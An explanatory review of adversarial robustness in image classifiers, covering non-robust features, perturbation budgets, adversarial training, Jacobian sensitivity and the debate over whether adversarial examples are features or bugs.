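# Non-robust features, texture bias and the robustness-accuracy trade-off in supervised learning

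## How a classifier's sensitivity to its input is defined and measured

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "dog". In supervised learning, engineers fit that function to examples with correct labels and judge it by how often it labels new examples correctly. These classifiers do well on pictures that resemble the training set, but they fail in ways that people mostly do not. Deliberate changes too faint for a person to notice can flip the label. A network may rely on the texture of an animal's coat where a person would rely on its outline. Blur, fog and noise that barely trouble a person reduce a network's accuracy. Training a network to withstand the faint, deliberate changes often lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026), a single-author preprint,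 proposes that the training objective contributes to all four failures, because it rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that should not matter. Judging that proposal requires a way to state how sensitive a classifier is to different changes in its input.

### Encoder, decoder and standard training

A neural classifier can be divided at any layer into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, $\phi$, turns the input $x$ (a list of pixel values) into another list of numbers, called the representation. The decoder, $h$, turns the representation into a score for each label, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make the division just before the last layer, so the decoder is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in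 the representation by a weight and adds up the results.

Standard training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ labelled examples:

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad f_\theta(x)=h(\phi(x)).$$

The loss $L$ grows as the score of the correct label falls behind the others. Statisticians call the procedure empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, because the average loss over a sample stands in for the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution. The formula evaluates $f_\theta$ only at the training inputs, so two functions that agree on those inputs have the same loss, even if one is nearly flat around each picture and the other changes steeply. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that a network with enough hidden units can represent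 a function that resists small perturbations, but that standard training does not require the fitted function to do so.

### Features, signal and nuisance

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function from the input to a real number. How furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is the brightness of its top left pixel. In a training set of cat and dog photographs, the animal's outline, the texture of its fur and a faint high-frequency pattern might all predict the label. The pattern is a ripple from one pixel to the next that no viewer would notice but that happens to be stronger in the cat photographs. A classifier can use any of the three to lower its loss, which doesn't depend on whether people can see the feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and a useful feature is non-robust if a small allowed perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation (the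 next section gives the formal version). The ripple is the most likely of the three to be non-robust because it is so faint.

A different distinction separates the signal, which is the part of the input that should determine the label once the classifier is in use, from nuisances, which are parts that should not. Here the outline is signal. The ripple is a nuisance if it comes from the camera that the cat photographers happened to own. Fur texture could be either, because real cats have cat fur but a classifier that must also recognise drawings and statues of cats cannot rely on it. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example, in which the label is whether a mammogram shows cancer and the nuisance is the hospital that took the image. Nothing in the training data marks which parts are signal and which are nuisances. Rajput proves,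 for a linear model with Gaussian data, that the predictor with the lowest expected squared error must respond to a nuisance that adds information about the label to what the signal provides. He states that calling something a nuisance is an interpretation of how people will use the classifier and is not part of the proof.

Rajput also distinguishes two ways in which a nuisance can correlate with the label. Under direct influence, the only case his theorem covers, the nuisance $n$ still carries information about the label $y$ once the signal $s$ is known, so $I(n;y\mid s)>0$. Suppose some of the animals are curled up so that the outline is ambiguous, but the ripple still reveals which photographer took the picture. The best possible predictor on the training distribution then has to use the ripple. Under screening, the nuisance adds no information about the label once the signal is known,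 so $I(n;y\mid s)=0$. This would happen if the ripple came from sharpening software that reacts to pointed ears, with some random variation. The ripple would still be more common in cat photographs, but it would add nothing to what the exact outline reveals about the label.

### Perturbation budgets, robust accuracy and adversarial training

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of changes to those values, and a budget $\varepsilon$ limits its size under a chosen norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move up or down by as much as eight steps, about 3% of the range, at the same time. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of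 squared changes, so an $\ell_2$ budget allows small changes to many values or larger changes to a few.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets the budgets at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and at 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for the larger pictures of ImageNet. The two CIFAR budgets allow different perturbations, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and budget. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 0.5 can change every value by a little over 2/255, or a single value by half its range. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general conversion for perturbations that change all $d$ input values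 by the same amount, $\varepsilon_2=\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt d$. A perturbation that changes every value in a CIFAR image by the full 8/255 therefore has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model err. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, so an input counts as an error if even one $\delta$ succeeds. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues note that for $\ell_p$ budgets it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead estimate it by running attacks, which search for a $\delta$ that raises the loss enough to change the predicted label. Because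 an attack can miss a $\delta$ that would succeed, the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. A March 2021 entry, then at the top of its CIFAR-10 table, had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack; adding another attack lowered the robust accuracy to 66.56%.

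Adversarial training puts the search for bad perturbations inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The usual method for it is projected gradient descent (PGD): start at a random point within the budget, take a small step that raises the loss, move back to the nearest allowed point if the step overshot, and repeat. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that each picture enters in its perturbed form with its original label. PGD only finds local maxima, so the protection is as good as the search. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several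 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. That is reassuring evidence about gradient-based attacks, though it cannot rule out rare, much worse points.

Choosing $S$ also takes judgement. It should contain only changes that do not alter the true label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that rotations, translations and smooth deformations are candidates too, and that the right set depends on the domain.

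### The Jacobian: total sensitivity and sensitivity along one direction

Robust accuracy counts failures. It does not reveal how far the representation moves under a perturbation, or which perturbations move it most. The Jacobian $J$ does. Its entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the representation changes as the $j$-th input value changes, and for a small perturbation

$$\phi(x+\delta)\approx\phi(x)+J\delta.$$

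The Frobenius norm, $\|J\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{ij}J_{ij}^2}$, summarises total sensitivity in one number. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) justifies this interpretation by adding independent Gaussian noise $\delta$ of variance $\sigma^2$ to every input value. The expected squared change in the output is then $\mathbb{E}\|J\delta\|^2$. When the square is expanded, the terms that pair two different input values average to zero, leaving $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$. The Frobenius norm thus measures the response to noise that favours no direction. The sensitivity in a single direction $w$ of unit length is $\|Jw\|$. Its largest value over all directions is the spectral norm, or largest singular value, of $J$, which bounds the response to any small perturbation of a given $\ell_2$ length.

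A linear example with two inputs shows how much information the total can leave out. Let $x_1$ be the strength of the cat's outline and $x_2$ the strength of the ripple.

| Model | Output | Total sensitivity | Along the outline | Along the ripple | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5x_1$ | 5 | 5 | 0 | (1, 0), size 5 |
| B | $3x_1+4x_2$ | 5 | 3 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8), size 5 |
| C | $(3.54x_1,\ 3.54x_2)$ | 5 | 3.54 | 3.54 | none; size 3.54 everywhere |

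Random noise affects A and B equally, but changing only the ripple by 0.1 has no effect on A and changes B by 0.4. Model C, whose representation has two numbers, has the same total sensitivity spread evenly across directions, so its worst case is milder than that of A or B. Training that lowers $\|J\|_F$ may therefore leave the remaining sensitivity in a harmful direction, and training that reduces sensitivity in the worst direction may leave much of it in the others.

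Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) and a particular loss on the scores is equivalent to penalising the largest stretch of the Jacobian around the data. In their experiments, adversarial perturbations lined up with the directions of largest stretch.

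Jacobian norms are not always comparable between networks. Doubling every number in the representation and halving the decoder's weights doubles $\|J\|_F$ without changing any prediction. For this reason, the minimum sensitivity to the nuisance that Rajput derives for the encoder depends on the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify a difference between two representations. Papers also differ in which output they differentiate. Novak and colleagues use the class probabilities, Roth and colleagues use the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, and Rajput uses the encoder's output, so their numbers are not on the same scale.

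### Why many tiny changes add up

Consider a linear score $w^\top x=\sum_j w_jx_j$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$. The most damaging perturbation moves every input value by the full $\varepsilon$, in the direction that the sign of its weight dictates, so that no contribution cancels another. To raise the score, set $\delta_j=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$ (to lower it, reverse every sign), and the score moves by

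$$\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|.$$

If a linear classifier gives each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image a weight of magnitude 0.01, changing one value by 8/255 changes the output by about 0.0003. Changing every value by that amount, with signs chosen to match the weights, changes the output by about 0.96. With random signs the changes mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail on a chosen perturbation of the same size.

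Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This change is much larger than 8/255, but the digits are almost pure black and white and stay legible. They expected the damage to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate to order $\sqrt d$, because initial weights usually shrink like $1/\sqrt d$.

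Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how well the argument applies to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are exactly linear within small regions of input space. It found that a clean image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, with more boundaries along the adversarial direction than along a random one, and concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that first-order predictions closely matched the damage they measured. Both findings can be true, because a function can stay almost linear along a path that crosses many boundaries if its slope changes little at each one. The weighted sum is therefore only an approximation for a deep network, but it is often a good one.

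### Three different changes to the input

Claims about robustness often conflate adversarial perturbations, common corruptions and changed correlations. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give separate formulas for the first two. Corruption robustness is an average over a set $C$ of corruptions, $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]$, while adversarial robustness is a minimum over small perturbations, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}P(f(x+\delta)=y)$. Read literally, the second formula uses one $\delta$ for all images, whereas robust accuracy as RobustBench defines it allows a different $\delta$ for each image, which is a stricter test. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. Fog is visible and may change every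 pixel by far more than 8/255, but it is not designed using a particular network's weights.

A classifier that withstands random changes to its input may still fail on adversarial ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random shifts of $\pm\varepsilon$ at each pixel. It misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

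A change in correlation alters only the proportions of different kinds of image. Suppose the ripple appears in 95% of the cat photographs and 5% of the dog photographs during training, and in half of each afterwards. Any of the new photographs could have appeared in the training set. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) defines this kind of shift by two conditions: the label frequencies stay the same, and so does the distribution of images given the label and the nuisance attribute. Its example is a set of celebrity portraits in which most men have dark hair, so a model may misclassify a blond man. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which the training set contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while colour and shape are independent in the test set. If shape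 is the label, colour adds no information once the shape is known, so this is a case of screening and Rajput's theorem does not cover it. A classifier can still learn to rely on colour, because colour alone fits the training data perfectly.

Nuisances and non-robust features are therefore not always the same. Fur texture can keep most of its correlation with the label under any change of 8/255 but lose all of it when the classifier is applied to statues of cats. As far as one can tell from the training data, the ripple might be a real property of fine cat hair that holds wherever the classifier is used, yet an attacker could still erase it by changing each pixel value by a few steps.

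## Experiments that separate robust from non-robust features

A pattern too faint for people to notice can lower the training loss as much as a visible outline if it predicts the label equally well. To test whether real photographs contain such patterns and whether networks rely on them, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt training sets so that only some of the features still predicted the label. Later researchers have reproduced their main results but disagree about how much of adversarial vulnerability those results explain.

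### Usefulness with and without an attacker

The definitions assume two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and scale every feature $f$ to have mean zero and variance one over the data distribution $D$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the average stays at or above $\gamma$ when an attacker changes every input in the most damaging way allowed:

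$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma ,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations of $x$. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$. Its average under attack is therefore negative, so the attacker can make it point, on balance, to the wrong class.

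An example with invented numbers shows how the ripple can be both very useful and very fragile. Suppose it shifts each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-sized picture by 1/255, in a fixed pattern of ups and downs for cats and the reverse for dogs. Each value also varies independently from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 20/255. A single value then has a correlation of only 0.05 with the label, but the sum of all the values, with signs that match the pattern, has a correlation of 0.94. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can shift every value eight times as far as the ripple does and so reduce the average of $y\cdot f$ from 0.94 to about −6.6. With a budget of 0.5/255, the attacker can only halve the average, so the ripple is then a robust feature by the definition.

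In the simplest version of the model, the classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of features, and the loss is the negative of the average product of that sum and the label. Standard training on this loss rewards a feature only for its usefulness, whereas under adversarial training any weight on a non-robust feature can raise the loss. (In a toy model in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 features that were non-robust by design.)

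A feature can meet the definitions of useful and non-robust even when the image contains no fragile pattern that predicts the label. For example, a feature could add a score for the cat's outline to a large multiple of the brightness of one corner pixel, which is unrelated to the label. The sum still correlates with the label because of the outline, but a small change to the pixel can reverse the sum's sign. Ilyas and colleagues credit this observation to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) and concede that their definitions admit such combinations. They reply that these combinations cannot explain their experimental results, because a network could not learn to recognise cats from changes to a meaningless pixel.

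### Rebuilding a training set from a robust network's features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues instead let an adversarially trained network decide what to keep. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For every training image $x$ with label $y$, they then drew another training image at random, regardless of its class, and changed its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's representation of it came close to its representation of $x$:

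$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 ,$$

where $g$ is the robust network's encoder. After 1,000 steps the result $x_r$ entered the new training set with the label $y$.

The random starting image supplies everything in $x_r$ that the robust network ignores. Its non-robust features stay in $x_r$, but they no longer predict $y$ because they came from an image of a random class. This assumes that gradient descent doesn't change the ignored features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check directly. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. To a person, the control images mostly resemble their random starting images, so the labels look wrong.

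They then trained new networks on each set in the standard way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The robust accuracies below are for $\ell_2$ budgets.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
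| Standard, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified set produced a network that withstood many attacks, although its loss did not reward robustness. Training on the control set gave slightly better clean accuracy but almost no robustness, so the rebuilding procedure alone does not explain the difference. Building the images from random noise instead of photographs gave similar robustness, with 29.40% robust accuracy at the larger perturbation budget. Longer and different attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered robust accuracy by no more than two points. Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern when the new networks had a different architecture from the network used to build the set, which is evidence against the images merely encoding that first network's weights.

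Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. The experiment supports that, but it does not remove the need for adversarial training, which had already selected the features. At the larger perturbation budget, the network trained on the robustified images had less than a third of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. They attribute the shortfall partly to ordinary overfitting to the robustified images and partly to the difference between those images and real ones.

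Later tests make the shortfall look more serious. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, the stronger sequence of attacks that RobustBench uses, to test networks trained on robustified CIFAR-10 sets. Robust accuracy was 18.93% for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 and 12.37% for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The $\ell_2$ figure also depended on data augmentation (random flips, crops and colour changes during training), rising from 8.24% with none to 20.76% with all of them. Because routine preprocessing can more than double the robust accuracy, these results are weak evidence for a claim about the data alone.

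Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Their network trained on the robustified set had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255 its robust accuracy fell to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network still had 61.6%. They found little support for one possible explanation of this gap, that robust features are not enough and adversarial training also repairs some weakness unrelated to features. Most successful attacks on the network at 8/255 also changed the predictions of other networks trained on the same set from different random starts, which they take as a sign that the attacks altered features of the data. They then used the network to build a second robustified set, and its images looked more like those of the control set than those of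 the first robustified set. This comparison was by eye, so it is weaker evidence than the transfer figures.

They argue that the robustified images still contain non-robust features, because a network can build robust features out of non-robust ones. They cite Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021). That paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, extended the feature account and found that robust and non-robust features are entangled. A new network trained on the robustified images can use the non-robust features and ignore the robust features built from them. If they are right, matching a robust network's representation only partly separates the two kinds of feature, and this experiment is the weaker half of the evidence.

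### Training on images that look mislabelled

In the other half of the experiments, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, they argued, only non-robust features were useful for training a network. For every training image, they chose a target class $t$, used projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that made a network trained in the standard way assign the image to $t$, and stored the perturbed image under the label $t$. The $\ell_2$ budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. To a person, these sets look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

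The two versions of the set assign the target differently. In the random-target set, $t$ is a random class, so the visible content of a picture has no relation to its label. In the fixed-target set, $t$ is the class that follows the picture's original class in the list. If cats come just before dogs, every picture labelled "dog" shows a cat with a perturbation toward dog. Outlines and fur then predict the new label well during training, but a network that learned them would classify cats in the real test set as dogs.

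New networks trained on the random-target sets correctly classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images and 87.9% of those in Restricted ImageNet. Networks trained on the fixed-target sets scored 43.7% and 64.4%, and those trained on the original, correctly labelled images scored 95.3% and 96.6%. Crawford and colleagues later obtained 62.0% and 33.4% with their CIFAR-10 versions of the two sets, compared with 10% for guessing. The Restricted ImageNet scores are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 classes are breeds of dog. If the test set keeps ImageNet's proportions, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score about 58%, although training on the relabelled sets doesn't favour that answer.

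The fixed-target result is the stronger evidence of the two because the network could have used a visible, robust cue for every training label, yet it still learned enough from the perturbations to classify real images well above chance. The result is also evidence against the view that adversarial examples exploit accidental patterns in a finite training sample. A new network would not learn to recognise unmodified test images from perturbations that exploited only such patterns.

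In August 2019 the online journal Distill published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a set of responses to these experiments introduced by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019). In one response, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations toward the target class might also contain faint robust cues. A slightly stronger dog-like outline, repeated over thousands of pictures, could teach a network something about real dogs. Goh showed that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy on a random-target set. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge the effect and describe it as small. Their fixed-target set is better protected because the robust features of its original pictures point to the wrong answer, and any leak from the perturbation has to overcome them.

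Eric Wallace, another contributor, argued that the relabelled experiments are a case of distillation, in which a network learns from the labels another model assigns. This can work even when the images are unperturbed and the labels are wrong, because a picture that the model mistakes for a dog probably contains something the model associates with dogs. A network trained on enough such mistakes picks up part of what the model has learned. Wallace's explanation fits the results, but it doesn't specify what information is passed on, and features are still needed to account for that. In the random-target set, the experimenters chose the class without regard to the image, so the unperturbed content contains no information about it. Anything the new network learns about the target class must come from the perturbation, and it must also be present in real test images, or accuracy on them would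 stay near chance.

Nakkiran (2019) raises a stronger objection to the general claim. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* constructs adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models and teach a new network nothing about the true classes. Each step of the attack pushes one network toward the target class while keeping a group of separately trained copies confident in the original class. Crawford and colleagues used this kind of attack to rebuild both relabelled CIFAR-10 sets. Training on them gave test accuracies close to chance, 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for fixed targets, although the images were still adversarial for the attacked network. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, meaning flaws of one classifier that do not reflect any pattern in the data.

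Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They reply that they never claimed non-robust features were the only source of vulnerability, and that useful non-robust features are enough to keep models vulnerable wherever training does not discourage their use. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) credit the exchange with refining their understanding of adversarial examples. The narrower claim survives the exchange, but the claim in the paper's title that adversarial examples are not bugs is too strong. The bug result also bears on Wallace's point. The labels in Nakkiran's sets also come from attacks on a trained model, yet new networks learn almost nothing from them, so pairing images with a model's errors is not enough by itself for new networks to learn.

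### Why an attack on one network fools another

Attackers often have no access to the network they want to fool, but they can train their own and compute perturbations for it. Many of these perturbations also fool the target network, even if it has a different architecture and was trained on a separate sample, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is hard to explain if adversarial examples are idiosyncrasies of one set of weights, but the non-robust feature account predicts it. If a non-robust feature is in the data, both networks are likely to learn it, and erasing it will make both less accurate.

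Ilyas and colleagues also built a fixed-target set by attacking a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. An architecture that learns well from this set presumably picks up the features that the ResNet-50 uses, so attacks on the ResNet-50 should transfer well to a standard network of that architecture. As predicted, the architectures with higher test accuracy after training on the set were also more susceptible to transferred attacks. Five architectures are enough to show a trend but not to rule out a common cause, such as some architectures being more similar to ResNet-50 than others. Nakkiran's bugs are a complementary case, because these perturbations do not transfer between networks and networks trained on them do not classify ordinary test images well.

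### The same features under other learning objectives

Li and colleagues asked whether the non-robust features that supervised networks use would also help networks that learn without labels. They compared supervised learning with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and different representations to copies of different images. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

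Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small images from 200 ImageNet classes), using the representation-matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues with supervised networks as the source. They trained an encoder on each version under each of the four objectives, fitted a linear classifier to its representation, and measured its accuracy on the original test images. They defined relative usefulness as this accuracy divided by the accuracy reached by training on natural images with the same objective. A value of 1 means that the features are as useful as the full images for that objective.

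On CIFAR-10, the relative usefulness of the non-robust features was 0.433 under contrastive learning and 0.307 under the worst of the four objectives. The lowest value for robust features was 0.791. On Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust features reached 0.645 under supervised learning but only 0.141 with a diffusion model, where the robust features reached 0.861. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, so they are not "real" features.

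The low scores may only show that self-supervised encoders miss the non-robust pattern when something more conspicuous is present, in which case they would be weak evidence about what the pattern contains. The visible content of each image in these sets comes from an unrelated photograph, and an encoder trained without labels will probably represent that content and treat the faint pattern as noise. Another experiment makes this explanation less convincing. The researchers generated non-robust images from self-supervised networks, starting from random noise so that no photograph competed with the pattern. A new contrastive network trained on images made with a contrastive network reached 60.02% on CIFAR-10, but a supervised network trained on the same images reached only 18.71%. Images made with a diffusion model gave 31.08% under the diffusion objective and 14.07% under supervised learning.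 The result for masked-image modeling is less clear-cut, with 22.19% under its own objective and 21.65% under the contrastive one.

Li and colleagues found the same divisions in attacks. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training objectives, even with the same architecture. An attack on the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a direct attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.78%. Part of the separation came from how they set up the attack. When they removed the random augmentations and the extra output layer that contrastive learning uses, accuracy fell to 59.76%, and a simplified attack that only pushed the representation away from that of the clean image reduced it to 33.20%.

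These results are consistent with the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which requires only that a feature correlate with the label. A ripple that predicts "cat" in the test set is useful in that sense even if it doesn't help a diffusion model. But the results also show that the fragile patterns a network uses depend heavily on its objective. This challenges the suggestion that non-robust features are as much a part of the visual world as tails and ears, and that a learner avoids them only if it shares human limitations.

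Networks trained without labels were also fragile, so these results don't show that labels cause fragility. The contrastive network had its own non-robust features, which were useful for its own objective. Encoders trained on the robustified sets with objectives other than the supervised one were also easy to attack. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, a contrastive encoder trained on a robustified set kept a robust accuracy of 0.23%, compared with 3.52% for a supervised encoder trained on the same set. An explanation that blames the supervised loss, as Rajput's does, must also cover fragile networks that never used that loss. Otherwise, it explains only which fragile features appear when the loss uses labels.

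### Patterns taken from the dataset without attacking a network

The experiments above all use a trained network to find the non-robust features, so distillation and leakage remain open objections. A cleaner test would derive a fragile pattern from the dataset before trying it on a network. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski attempt this for ImageNet in *Statistical Adversaries* (preprint, July 2026). They look for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, use statistical controls to discard chance correlations, and add the remaining patterns to images. The patterns shifted predictions toward the associated class in several architectures, and did so more selectively than generic corruptions.

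Mandal and colleagues study directions constructed without attacking any victim or stand-in network, so flaws peculiar to one network cannot have shaped them. The preprint is therefore good evidence that some vulnerabilities originate in the dataset. However, the directions have a milder effect than an ordinary adversarial attack. They tend to move the target class up the network's ranking, often into the top few, without consistently making it the first choice. The results establish that dataset statistics can push a network toward an error, but not that a standard gradient-based attack uses the same statistics.

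Earlier work on backdoors supports the same conclusion. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a trigger in the training data, such as a small patch that always appears with one label, and later uses it to control the trained model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes triggers that work although nobody planted them. Triggers constructed using 100 images and three ImageNet networks remained effective on other architectures trained on the same data. The paper infers that the dataset is an important root cause and suggests that the networks may learn similar low-level spurious features. Because the triggers were constructed by attacking networks, the evidence that the dataset is responsible comes from their transfer to other architectures.

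*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives "tennis ball" as an example of a class with a natural backdoor in unmodified ImageNet, where a small change to an image at test time is enough to induce that label. It also argues that, without strong assumptions about the data's structure, no method can tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already there. Both are patterns that a network can use to predict a label. This work on security reaches the same position that Ilyas and colleagues take on adversarial perturbations.

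### How many adversarial examples exploit features of the data

Once both sides accept that adversarial examples can exploit both features and bugs, they disagree only about the proportions. Crawford and colleagues offer a way to measure these. For each network under attack, they train four more with the same architecture, data and settings but different random starting weights, and average the four outputs. A perturbation that changes a feature of the data should also change this average, because the four networks have probably learned the same feature, while one that exploits a flaw in the attacked network's weights should barely affect it.

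The measure, written $JS_\Delta$, compares the averaged output on the original image with the averaged output on the perturbed one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It then divides by the typical distance between two clean images from the original and target classes:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y_{\text{src}},\,y_{\text{adv}}}} .$$

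Here $\tilde f$ is the average of the four networks, and $\rho$ is the typical distance between clean pairs (unrelated to the $\rho$ in the definition of usefulness). A value near 1 means that, for the four networks, the change is as large as the change from a real cat to a real dog, while a value near 0 indicates a bug.

Two checks support this interpretation. New networks learned almost nothing from Nakkiran-style examples, which have a low $JS_\Delta$ by design, and reached accuracies of only 11.3% and 7.8%. These examples also proved fragile when Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in ordinary training to adversarial test images made with a budget of 16/255. Images from a standard attack kept the target label in 95.1% of cases. Among the Nakkiran-style images, only 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to their correct label.

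The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with a 100-step targeted $\ell_\infty$ attack. The last two columns are shares of the successful attacks only.

| Network | Budget | Robust accuracy | $JS_\Delta$ below 0.01 | $JS_\Delta$ below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
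| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

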